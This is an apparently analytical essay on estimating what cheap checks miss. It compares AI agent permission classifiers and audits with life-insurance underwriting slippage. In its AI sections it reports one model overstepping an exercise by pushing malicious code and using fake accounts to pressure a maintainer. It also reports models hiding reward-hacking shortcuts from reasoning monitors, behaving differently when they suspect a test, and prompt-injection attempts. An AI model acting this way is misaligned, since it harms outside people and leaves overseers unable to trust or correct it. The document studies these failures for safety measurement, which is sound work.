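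Anthropic also could not have worked out from the disagreements alone how many dangerous commands the testers and the classifier both missed. The usual method assumes that their errors are independent. The classifier blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused, or 95.8%. If it caught the same share of all dangerous commands, its 937 blocks would imply about 978 in total. Testers and classifier together stopped 943, which leaves about 35 that neither stopped. The actual number was 110. The classifier missed 12% of the dangerous commands that testers approved and 4% of those they refused, a difference too large to be due to chance. Even this fairly mild overlap in errors reduced the estimate to about a third of the actual number.

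Slippage here is strongly negative. The testers would have let 910 dangerous commands through, and the classifier would have let 116 through. Adding a tester as a second check after the classifier would have helped little, because the testers refused only 6 of those 116. Switching to the classifier lets more failures through only if the reviewers it replaces were catching more than 89% of them. A reviewer who caught 95%, for example, would let about 53 through, less than half as many as the classifier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

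Fatigue seems to explain part of the testers' poor result. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Even 17% is very low, given that the reviewers were fresh and the commands were clearly dangerous. The testers were working on someone else's code, so their overall refusal rate of 13.6% may understate how often users refuse such commands in their own projects.

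The post doesn't say how many different commands were in the test. If many testers saw the same few commands, the figure for people is still informative, but the classifier faced far fewer than 1,053 separate tests, and its 89% is less certain than the sample size suggests. The post also doesn't report a false alarm rate, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that people tire of confirming actions, but noted that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through.

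Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety systems flag a larger share of auto mode sessions, many of them harmless, auto mode would look safer than it is. Users also chose their own mode, probably based partly on how risky the job was.

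Two outside companies also tested auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models by hiding instructions in material the models read, and none succeeded in auto mode. We can learn very little about the classifier from this result, because attacks on the latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average.

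### The independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reported a much higher miss rate. The researchers wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance work, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting outdated files. The requests were deliberately vague about which items the agent could act on, and the acceptable and forbidden items closely resembled each other. For each request, a fixed rule determined which items were acceptable.

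Claude Code attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of these affected a forbidden item. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81%. The 95% range, which accounts for related actions within a request, is 74% to 87%. Auto mode also blocked 20% of the acceptable actions.

An AI judge, Claude Opus, decided whether each action broke the rule. A person independently labelled 50 of the actions and agreed with the judge on 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. The miss rate depends more on the kind of task, since file deletion accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. On the other three kinds of task combined, auto mode missed 37 of 58 forbidden actions, or 64%.

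Ji and colleagues say that their 81% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from accidents in ordinary work. They compared auto mode with running the agent without permission checks, and the share of tasks completed safely rose from 29.7% without checks to 32.8% with auto mode. They didn't measure how many of the missed actions a human would have stopped, so their test gives a miss rate but not slippage. If tired users would have approved nearly all of the same actions, switching to auto mode would have added few failures despite the 81% miss rate.

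### Why the miss rates differ so much

Part of the gap comes from whether the miss rate includes actions that the classifier never checks. Auto mode is designed to allow some kinds of action without consulting the classifier, and 51 of the 142 forbidden actions in the stress test were of those kinds. The classifier missed 64 of the other 91, or 70%. Including the 51 unchecked actions raises the miss rate to 81%. The 70% figure is the one to use for improving the classifier, while the 81% figure measures how many forbidden actions go ahead, since a deleted file is lost whether or not the classifier checked the deletion.

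The labels matter even more. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 requests on later versions of Claude Code and two rival products. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%), Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%) and Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%). But 132 of these 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the user might have asked the agent to delete old files from a project, while the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files.

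Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again. Claude Code's miss rate fell to 8%, Qwen Code's to 20% and Codex's to between 20% and 26%. All three also blocked fewer acceptable actions. When the agents repeated the tasks from the beginning with the rules stated, they attempted no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

Whether the 132 actions count as missed failures depends on the purpose of the estimate. Deleting a colleague's files does harm even if nobody told the agent not to, so a developer estimating total harm should count these actions. But slippage includes only failures that the expensive oversight would have stopped. A specialist who reads the same record without knowing the rule would probably approve the action too. A user who knows whose files they are might refuse, if they are still paying attention.

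The checkers' verdicts also vary from one run to the next. On the same 24 actions, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 in three separate runs, so a single run could have given a miss rate anywhere from 42% to 67%. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the checker's model with a stronger one, and misses fell from 10 to 1. The drop doesn't show that the stronger model judged the actions better, because it had refused to answer at the second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, the checker also blocked 134 of 224 acceptable actions in a separate set, up from 23.

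The figures for Claude Code's classifier, which Anthropic updated between tests, range from 5.7% to 81%:

| Test | Failures tested | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, March: real cases | 52 | 17% |
| Anthropic, August: clearly dangerous planted commands | 1,053 | 11% |
| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous requests, all actions | 142 | 81% |
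| Ji and colleagues: only actions the classifier saw | 91 | 70% |
| Yang and colleagues: ambiguous requests, later version | 24 | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues: same actions with the rules stated | 24 | 8% |

An overall miss rate is an average over different kinds of failure, so it depends on how common each kind is in the test. Suppose a classifier misses 11% of clearly dangerous actions and 70% of ambiguous ones. If nine in ten dangerous actions are clear, its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 70% = 17%. If only half are clear, it is about 40%. A developer can measure the miss rate for each kind with a purpose-built test, but it needs to randomly audit its own records to learn how common each kind is. Yang and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a miss rate also describe how they labelled the cases, which rules the requests contained and what information the checker could see.

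### What planted failures can measure

Planting failures avoids the need for a perfect reference, because whoever plants a failure already knows the right answer. It is also the most direct way to count the failures that both checks miss, like the 110 commands in Anthropic's test. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) used this method at OpenAI to compare human code reviewers with AI models, and the models caught many more of the planted bugs. The human reviewers were contractors who sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, so the result doesn't show how the best human reviewers would have done.

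A planted failure may be easier or harder to catch than a real one. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced a planted defect. When the automatic checks didn't reveal the defect, participants fixed it in 28 of 71 cases (39%). The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different choice of defects could have led to a very different conclusion about human reviewers. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they got wrong.

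Airports have long experience with planted failures. Many of them insert stored X-ray images of weapons into the images of real bags to keep screeners alert and identify those who miss too much. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, point out that some of the combined images look unrealistic. A screener who recognises the fakes will score better on them than on real weapons, and an AI checker might likewise notice signs that a case is staged.

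People also search harder when they expect to find something. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may account for some of that increase. In the timed browser game in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players approved or refused an agent's commands. The game warned them about threats, which made up about 34% of the commands, and they missed about a third of the threats. Anthropic's testers had no warning, met one dangerous command in a session and missed it 86% of the time. The commands and the people also differed, so rarity and surprise may explain only part of the gap.

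The invented developer could plant 200 failures among the 26,000 flagged and sampled records that its specialists read each month. This would cost $1,000 in reading time and raise the share of failures only from about 7.7% to 8.4%. If the specialists caught 160, their catch rate would be 80%, with an uncertainty range of 74% to 85%. The developer shouldn't draw all 200 from failures that specialists have already caught, because those are the kind they can spot. Adding failures from customer complaints and past incidents, and ones that engineers build on purpose, would give a better sample, though still not a random one.

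That test would measure how well specialists do now. To measure how well they did when they read every record, the developer would have to plant failures about as sparsely as real ones occurred then, roughly one in 270 records. Specialists would have to read about 54,000 records to encounter 200 planted failures, which would cost around $270,000. A developer whose specialists still read every record would pay only for the 200 extra records, which is a good reason to run the test before the switch.

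## When behaviour changes because the costly check is gone

If the developer measures the classifier's miss rate while specialists still read every record, users know during the test that their records will be read. After the switch, users may behave differently, and the miss rate may rise even if the classifier hasn't changed.

Life insurers have names for two changes of this kind. The *sentinel effect* is people's tendency to disclose more truthfully when they expect a test. A smoker who expects a urine test has little to gain by denying the habit, but one who expects no test may get a cheaper policy by doing so. *Antiselection* is the tendency of high-risk people to apply through whichever route is least likely to test them, which changes who applies and for how much cover.

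### What old applications leave out

Suppose an insurer plans to drop its blood test and rely on a questionnaire and a prescription search. It tries the new process on 10,000 old applications, 300 of them from people with a disqualifying condition. These applicants expected a blood test, so 240 of them admitted the condition on the questionnaire. The search finds half of those who conceal it, so 30 of the other 60 get through.

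After the insurer drops the blood test, perhaps only 150 of a similar 300 applicants admit the condition. If word spreads that there is no test, another 100 people with such conditions might apply, all concealing them.

| | Old applications | Fewer people disclose | Fewer disclose and 100 more apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with the condition | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| Admit it on the questionnaire | 240 | 150 | 150 |
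| Conceal it, but the search finds it | 30 | 75 | 125 |
| Get through | 30 | 75 | 125 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 25% | 31% |

The search works as well as before, but more than four times as many people get through. The insurer couldn't have seen this in its old files, because the people who filled in those questionnaires expected a blood test, and the 100 extra applicants weren't among them.

Morant notes that random holdouts and post-issue audits capture these effects to varying degrees. Both use people who applied under the new rules, though withdrawals can distort the holdouts. Munich Re treats an unusually high withdrawal rate as a possible sign that a programme is attracting bad risks.

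Sales agents can add to antiselection. Reitano suggests that they tend to submit doubtful applicants for policies just below the size that requires an exam. Suppose a large policy pays the agent a $1,000 commission but has only a 40% chance of going through, because the applicant may fail the exam or change their mind. The agent's expected commission is $400. A slightly smaller policy without an exam, with a $900 commission and an 80% chance of going through, is worth $720 on average. The agent also has a lot of influence over what the applicant writes on the questionnaire.

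Healthy people can also leave the fast route. Some Canadian insurers let applicants choose full underwriting if they think it will get them a better price, and Munich Re warns that those who stay in the fast route may be less healthy as a result.

AI evaluators also test their checks on old cases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations and estimated the monitor's miss rate on examples that people had already found. AISI treats the monitor's counts of cheating as lower bounds. A later model may cheat in ways that don't appear in those examples.

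### How a strong check can look worthless

Antiselection can also distort a comparison between two checks that are both still in use. In Reitano's hypothetical example, a weak check finds half the share of bad risks that a strong one finds, but attracts twice as many of them. Suppose, for instance, that an insurer requires an exam for policies above $250,000 and uses only a questionnaire below that.

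| Per 10,000 applications | Questionnaire, below $250,000 | Exam, above $250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad risks who apply | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share the check finds | 40% | 80% |
| Bad risks found | 400 | 400 |
| Bad risks missed | 600 | 100 |

Each check changes 4% of decisions. If each changed decision saves $12 per $1,000 of cover, each check appears to save $0.48 per $1,000. An insurer that values checks by counting the decisions they change would conclude that the exam adds nothing and might raise the limit to $500,000.

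Bad risks can then ask for up to $500,000 without an exam. If they apply at the same rate as below the old limit, there will be 1,000 of them in every 10,000 applications for policies between $250,000 and $500,000. The questionnaire finds 400 of them, as many as the exam did, but it misses 600, while the exam missed 100. An insurer that tracked only the bad risks it found would not notice the extra 500 it missed.

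Among these new applicants, the exam would have found 800 bad risks and saved $0.96 per $1,000 of cover. The exam is therefore worth $0.48 per $1,000 more than the questionnaire, or $192 on a $400,000 policy. Reitano calls this the exam's *preventive value*. The prospective method leaves this value out because the people the exam deters are never among the cases it catches.

Comparing actual deaths would reveal the mistake, because deaths depend on who applied as well as whom the insurer accepted. But the comparison would take years, and Reitano knew of no accurate way to quantify antiselection.

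A developer could make the same mistake if specialists read only jobs above a risk threshold. Suppose the specialists confirm failures in 0.2% of those jobs, and the classifier finds failures in 0.2% of the rest. The specialists might look no better than the classifier because users have learned to keep questionable jobs below the threshold.

### Users who learn what gets through

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how users of AI agents adapt to a classifier. The closest parallel is Reitano's account of sales agents, which he offers as a hypothesis. Users don't need bad intentions to adapt. If a flag delays a job by a day, they will tend to keep the job templates that pass and abandon those that don't. Some of the templates they keep will be better, and others will fail in ways the classifier doesn't detect.

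In the audit of 6,000 records, the developer estimated that its classifier caught 2,000 failures a month and missed 980. Suppose users replace half of the jobs that produced the caught failures. If the new jobs are sound, the classifier catches 1,000 failures and still misses 980. If the new jobs fail just as often but the classifier passes them, it catches 1,000 failures and misses 1,980, so the miss rate doubles from 33% to 66%.

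In both cases, the specialists who read flagged records would see that confirmed failures had halved. Only a fairly large audit of passed records could distinguish the cases. An audit of 6,000 records would find about 6 failures in the first case and 12 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An audit of 24,000 records, costing $120,000, would find about 24 and 48, a much clearer difference.

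### Models trained against the cheap check

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the classifier's verdict is part of the score, a failure that the classifier misses scores as high as a success.

Suppose a model produces 900 incomplete logs and 100 false claims to have finished a job. The classifier misses 10% of the incomplete logs and 70% of the false claims, so it misses 160 of the 1,000 failures, or 16%. Training against the classifier then cuts the incomplete logs to 90 but leaves the false claims at 100, because most of them go unpunished. Now the classifier misses 79 of the 190 failures, or 42%.

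The developer is better off, since missed failures have halved. But it will badly underestimate them if it still relies on the old miss rate. The classifier catches 111 failures, which at a miss rate of 16% would imply only 21 missed ones.

Training can also make hidden failures more common. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI study, found that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs, and that a weaker model could be the monitor. However, the check depends on the model still writing down what it is doing.

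*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Solution features associated with shortcuts also became 26% more common, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

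If we treat the 26% as a rise in the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start of training there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, and mentioned shortcuts fell from about 89 to 80. The 61% refers to the frequency of hacking-related terms, which fell much further than the number of mentioned shortcuts. A developer that judged progress by those terms would have reported a large improvement while shortcuts were increasing.

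A monitor that looks only for shortcuts the model mentions will miss all the unmentioned ones. It would have missed at least 11% of shortcuts at the start of training and at least 36% at the end, so test results from the start would have been seriously out of date by the end.

This was a single small run and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. Google compared it with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the penalty. Talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline.

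### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites work by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic showing that advanced models can already tell tests from real use very reliably. Some of them reason about how to respond. A model might, for example, deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or act more cooperatively than it would in ordinary use.

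Work by AISI shows how this can complicate a safety result. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. According to AISI (2026), in the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

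*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of this kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

The newer Anthropic models also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended, while Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they can't be confident that better alignment explains the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from training or from awareness of the test.

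A model's awareness of being tested could greatly lower its measured attack rate. For example, a model might attack in 60% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 2% of runs, the measured attack rate is about 59%. If a later version suspects a test in 95% of runs, the measured rate is 3%, even though its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

It is hard to correct for this by counting the runs in which a model mentions a test. Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test unprompted in 2% of runs, but when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers said it was at least partly an alignment test. The question may have suggested that answer, but a model could also suspect a test without saying so.

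A test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it wrote that its tool results were fabricated. It might act differently if it believed real people were involved.

Asking a model about its conduct cannot replace watching what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the notes Mythos 5 was working from, adding evidence that its target was a real person outside the exercise. The more evidence they added, the more often the model said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 such edits.

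AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says AISI also found that models sometimes behaved differently when they were being monitored.

This gives the developer a reason to prefer records of real work to staged tests. If specialists choose records at random after the work is finished, the agent can't tell from a job whether somebody will read it. A holdout needs more care, because the agent could notice if its instructions or tools differed on the selected jobs.

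### Random audits that nobody can predict

Morant points out that random holdouts both provide data and restore some of the sentinel effect. For deterrence, users need to know that audits happen but not which jobs the developer will pick.

If specialists audit one in every 200 passed records, a user who cuts a corner once has a 0.5% chance of being audited. A user who does it in 100 jobs has a 39% chance that at least one of them will be audited, and for 500 jobs the chance is 92%. Audits at this rate may therefore discourage habitual corner-cutting, but they will do little to discourage a single reckless job. This is a harder problem for insurers, since most applicants apply only once.

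Deterrence also depends on the penalty for being caught. Suppose a user saves one hour by cutting a corner and loses 40 hours of access if an audit finds it. The shortcut is no longer worthwhile once the chance of an audit is above 1 in 40, or 2.5%. Auditing 2.5% of passed records would cost about $122,500 a month, compared with $24,500 for one in 200. The developer could impose a harsher penalty instead, but that would also punish users who were not at fault for their agents' failures.

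Auditing does not necessarily deter agents. A model has no account to lose, and an audit affects its later behaviour only if the developer acts on the result, for example by retraining it. For agents, an audit is mainly a way to measure failures.

### Keeping audit verdicts out of training

When specialists find a failure the classifier missed, engineers will want to train on it. Retraining the classifier on audited records doesn't spoil the next audit, because that audit uses new records.

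Training the agent on the specialists' verdicts is riskier because the agent may learn to fail in ways that specialists overlook, much as Google's model came to take more shortcuts without mentioning them. The developer would then have no better check that could reveal the problem.

Dragan and Popa cite the Gemini run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors include researchers at several leading AI companies, warns that the ability to monitor written reasoning may be fragile and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

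If the developer keeps the random audit out of training, it loses very few examples of failures, because 6,000 records contain only about six. The targeted audit described earlier would find about 245 failures in 4,900 suspicious records, and engineers can use those to improve the classifier. The developer can still fix the cause of any failure that the random audit finds. If an agent has deleted a customer's files, for example, the developer can restrict its permissions without training the agent on the audit result.

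*CoT Monitoring* found that adding a monitor to the training reward produced more capable and better aligned agents when the training optimised only lightly against it. A developer that keeps monitors out of training altogether gives up this benefit.

It also doesn't guarantee honest reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with a common training penalty that keeps a model close to its original version. Models trained with this penalty learned to take shortcuts while their written reasoning described solving the problem properly, even though the penalty wasn't meant to make them hide anything.

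### Adding a margin for lost deterrence

An insurer that estimates slippage from old applications can add a margin for the loss of the sentinel effect and for antiselection, as the early accelerated programmes did. Morant reports that around 2010 these programmes set premiums at the level US insurers normally charge people with roughly two to three times the standard mortality. By 2014 the added margin was 10% to 15%, and by 2019 insurers often charged the same premiums as for full underwriting.

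Adding a margin to the price customers pay can make antiselection worse. The early programmes were expensive, so healthy people had good reason to take an exam and buy a cheaper policy elsewhere. Few if any of these programmes met their sales targets, and the people they insured often died at higher rates than expected. A developer that adds a margin only to its own estimate avoids this problem, but may keep paying for reviews it doesn't need.

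The more basic objection is that such margins are guesses. According to Morant, accelerated programmes still had no credible death data in 2019, so insurers can't have based their margin cuts on it. They had added better data sources, which explains part of the reduction, but competition probably explains some too.

Leaving the margin out assumes that the old check deterred nobody, which is also a guess. The developer can at least work out whether its decision depends on the margin. Under the repair costs assumed earlier, slippage was about $343,000 a month, and replacing full reading with the classifier saved about $4.9 million. Lost deterrence would have to multiply the harm by 14 to cancel the saving, so the exact margin hardly matters. But if each deletion of a customer's files cost $20,000 instead of $2,000, slippage would be about $3.3 million, and a 50% increase would cancel the saving.

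After the switch, the developer can start to replace the guess with data. Suppose it had used old records to predict 600 missed failures a month, and it estimates 980 from the first audit. If neither the agents nor the mix of jobs has changed, the difference of 380 is an estimate of lost deterrence, though a weak one, because the 95% range around 980 includes 600.

A more direct approach would be to have specialists keep reading every record from a random 5% of customers, tell those customers, and compare their failure rate with everyone else's. The specialists would read about 50,000 records a month for $250,000 and find roughly 150 failures at the current rate. The developer would still detect only a large difference unless it also enlarged the audit of its other customers.

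## How well insurers' estimates have held up

An insurer can check a slippage estimate by auditing more applicants or by waiting to see how many customers die. US insurers have run many audits since the first accelerated programmes began in 2012, but few of their fast-route customers have died. So we know much more about whether their estimates agree with one another than about whether they are right.

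### Estimates before and after launch

Many insurers first estimated misclassification by re-running the fast rules on old applications. *Decline Mortality* (Nagel, 2024), a white paper for the reinsurer PartnerRe, reports that holdouts and post-issue audits have often found more misclassification than those studies indicated. Applicants who understated their weight or left out drug use, diabetes or high blood pressure often did more damage than smokers who hid their habit, which had been insurers' main worry about dropping the tests. This is what one would expect if people had answered more honestly when they knew a nurse would weigh them.

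Insurers' own figures may also have been too low. In Klein and Li's survey, 20 insurers gave the mortality they expected among fast-route customers in 2022, and on average it was 9% above that of fully underwritten ones. Klein and Li also estimated slippage from what 15 insurers' holdouts had found:

| Result of the holdout | Share of cases | Assumed relative mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Better class than the fast route gave | 8% | 75% |
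| Same class | 71% | 100% |
| Slightly worse | 13% | 125% |
| Much worse | 3% | 200% |
| Undisclosed smoker | 3% | 200% |
| Decline or postpone | 2% | 600% |

The weighted average is 117%, or slippage of 17%, and the last row contributes 10 of the 17 points. The gap between 9% and 17% shows how far apart two reasonable estimates for the same year can be. It doesn't prove that insurers were too optimistic, because the two groups of insurers differed and Klein and Li chose the mortality figures partly by judgement.

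Later surveys gave figures in between. PartnerRe's *Accelerated Underwriting* (2024), based on interviews with 25 insurers, reports average slippage of about 13%. In the *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025) by Gen Re, another reinsurer, 66% of insurers estimated their slippage at between 6% and 15%.

| Source | Basis | Average slippage | Range across insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Actuaries survey, 2019 | Holdouts and audits | 8% for each | Not given |
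| Klein and Li, for 2022 | Insurers' expectations | 9% | Below −10% to above 25% |
| Klein and Li, for 2022 | Holdouts | 17% | −4% to 70% |
| Klein and Li, for 2022 | Post-issue audits | 9% | 0% to 15% |
| Seeman and Herzog, 2013 to 2023 | Holdouts | 12% | Not given |
| Seeman and Herzog, 2013 to 2023 | Post-issue audits | 15% | Not given |
| PartnerRe, 2024 | Insurers' own figures | 13% | 4% to 25% |

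The averages are fairly close, but the ranges are wide. Some of the spread must come from real differences between programmes, and some from chance, since PartnerRe's simulation showed that identical programmes can produce very different results. PartnerRe also found that insurers calculate slippage in different ways and that some had difficulty reporting it. An insurer that adopted the industry average without auditing its own applicants could therefore badly misjudge its own slippage.

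### Why holdouts and audits disagree

Seeman and Herzog found more slippage in post-issue audits than in holdouts, while Klein and Li found less. Klein and Li suspect that their audit and holdout figures came from different sets of insurers, and only six insurers supplied audit results for 2022. Seeman and Herzog's evidence that audits show more slippage is stronger, because they saw the same pattern even within single programmes.

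*Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting*, Munich Re's follow-up, examines the causes. The audits confirmed the fast decision in 86% of cases and the holdouts in only 77%, yet the audits found more slippage. Holdouts include measurements of weight, cholesterol and nicotine, which reveal many people who belong one or two classes lower. They also find nine times as many people who deserved a better class as audits do. Audits rely mostly on doctors' files, which more often reveal undisclosed illness or drug use serious enough for the insurer to decline the applicant.

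Weight is the most common reason for misclassification in both methods, but each case usually adds little to slippage. An insurer that ranked its problems by frequency would start with weight and might overlook the rarer findings that cause most of the harm.

The 15% from audits may also overstate what insurers lost by waiving the exam. Seeman and Herzog note that doctors' files contain medical history that blood and urine tests often don't reveal. If full underwriting would have relied on those tests, an applicant whose problem appears only in the files would have got through the old process too. The audit still counts that case as slippage, although waiving the exam didn't cause it. But audits also miss some smokers whom a nicotine test would have caught.

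Of the more than 1,400 confirmed tobacco users in Seeman and Herzog's data, 40% had not disclosed the habit. The nondisclosure rate was 1.5 times as high in holdouts as in audits. *Accelerated Underwriting Analysis*, an article by Pickett and Kachelmuss based on data from the reinsurer RGA, reports that early programmes accepted only people who said they didn't use tobacco. Smokers who told the truth are missing from the sample in such a programme, so every smoker an audit finds is an undisclosed one. The 40% therefore doesn't mean that 40% of smokers lie on their applications.

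### Rising slippage

Slippage rose over the 11 years of Seeman and Herzog's data. New programmes joining the study explain part of the rise, but among programmes with several consecutive years of data, more had rising slippage than falling. Seeman and Herzog suggest that applicants may have learned about the route without blood tests and become less truthful, offsetting improvements in the insurers' rules. The evidence on smoking is weaker. Tobacco nondisclosure rose across the whole dataset, but it fell in about as many individual programmes as it rose in.

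Klein and Li's holdout figures moved in the same direction. On average, the holdout confirmed the fast decision in 79% of cases in 2019 and 71% in 2022. Insurers were also changing their programmes quickly in those years. Over a third of those that made changes cited the pandemic as a reason, and many raised the maximum policy size, so applicants' behaviour may explain only part of the decline. Whatever the cause, an insurer still using its 2019 estimate in 2022 would probably have underestimated slippage.

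Estimates agree better on which groups of customers have more slippage than on the size of the difference. Munich Re and RGA both find more slippage among men than among women, and less on large policies than on small ones. But men's slippage was more than 1.25 times women's in Seeman and Herzog's data, and 2.3 times women's in the RGA data that Pickett and Kachelmuss describe, where men were 40% above the programme average and women 40% below it. An insurer can be fairly confident in assuming more slippage for men, but it has little basis for choosing how much more.

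Insurers often collect more data on large policies and have an underwriter review more of them. This makes the cheap check stronger for those policies, so their lower slippage doesn't mean that wealthier people are more honest.

### What agreement with expectations is worth

In Gen Re's survey, 74% of insurers said slippage matched their current expectations. This doesn't show that their estimates predicted actual deaths, because Gen Re defines slippage as a ratio of two *expected* mortality rates. If an insurer sets its expectation from one audit and checks it with another, both figures depend on the same assumptions about how often each class of applicant dies.

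Nagel's figures show how much this could hide. He takes 2% as the typical share of missed declines. If their mortality is five times the standard, each adds four extra units of expected deaths, so together they raise slippage by 8 points. At nine times, they raise it by 16 points. Suppose an insurer assumes five times when the true figure is nine. If its audit finds every year that 2% of approved applicants should have been declined, it will calculate the same 8 points each time. Its estimates would match its expectations but be half as high as they should be.

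If the share of missed declines had risen to 4%, the audits would probably have revealed it. Repeated audits can therefore test an insurer's estimate of how many people it wrongly accepts, but not its estimate of how often those people die. Likewise, if the invented developer found one deletion of a customer's files in each month's audit and gave it a weight of 100, the monthly estimates would agree even if the average deletion did three times that much harm.

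Insurers can also adjust their expectations to match their estimates. They told Gen Re that they manage slippage to meet their expectations by consulting reinsurers, comparing themselves with other insurers and raising prices, among other steps. Some of these steps reduce slippage or cover its cost, but the first two could also persuade an insurer that 12% is normal. The survey doesn't report what insurers expected when they launched their programmes, which would test their forecasts better.

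Five of the 24 insurers that answered Gen Re's question on pricing make no allowance for slippage in their prices. They may cover it from other savings or have very little of it, but if they have the typical 6% to 15%, they have priced for too few deaths. PartnerRe's interviews suggest one reason for such gaps. Insurers widely acknowledged that they may have launched programmes too quickly, because of market pressure or the pandemic, and monitored them too little.

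### Waiting for the deaths

Insurers have not yet seen enough deaths to establish how accurate their estimates were. PartnerRe wrote in 2026 that credible, direct measurements of mortality in accelerated programmes were "many years away", and in July 2026 Hu and Kocisak described credible claims experience as "still emerging". Munich Re says the same of Canada, where the earliest programmes date from 2015.

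The insurers in Klein and Li's survey had few claims to analyse. One had received one claim in 2019, one in 2020 and six in 2021. Another reported 14 deaths in all, and several had none. Suppose full underwriting would also have led the insurer with 14 deaths to expect 14. The exact 95% range for a count of 14 runs from about 8 to 23, so true mortality could be between 45% below expectations and 68% above. To measure slippage of 10% to within 10 points either way, an insurer would need about 460 deaths. If one customer in 1,000 died each year, that would take 460,000 customer-years. Narrowing the range to 5 points either way would take four times as many deaths.

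Even a large number of deaths would be hard to interpret for some years. Programmes expanded during the pandemic, when deaths rose for reasons unrelated to underwriting. Wurzburger, Holland and Shaughnessy report in *Insights from Recent and Upcoming SOA Experience Studies* that the rise in 2021 was especially large in middle age, which affected the kind of policy that accelerated programmes mostly sell. An insurer that compared its fast-route customers with a pre-pandemic mortality table would wrongly attribute some of the pandemic's extra deaths to slippage.

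Insurers may also refuse to pay early claims, those made in the first two years of a policy, if the applicant concealed something important. An insurer that counted only the claims it paid would therefore miss some of the deaths. Among the insurers that answered Klein and Li, early claims that were denied or still pending rose from an average of 8% of accelerated claims in 2019 to 19% in 2021. For fully underwritten policies, the share stayed between 2% and 6%. The rise could reflect more dishonest applications, but some of the averages include insurers with only one or two claims, and new programmes have mostly early claims anyway.

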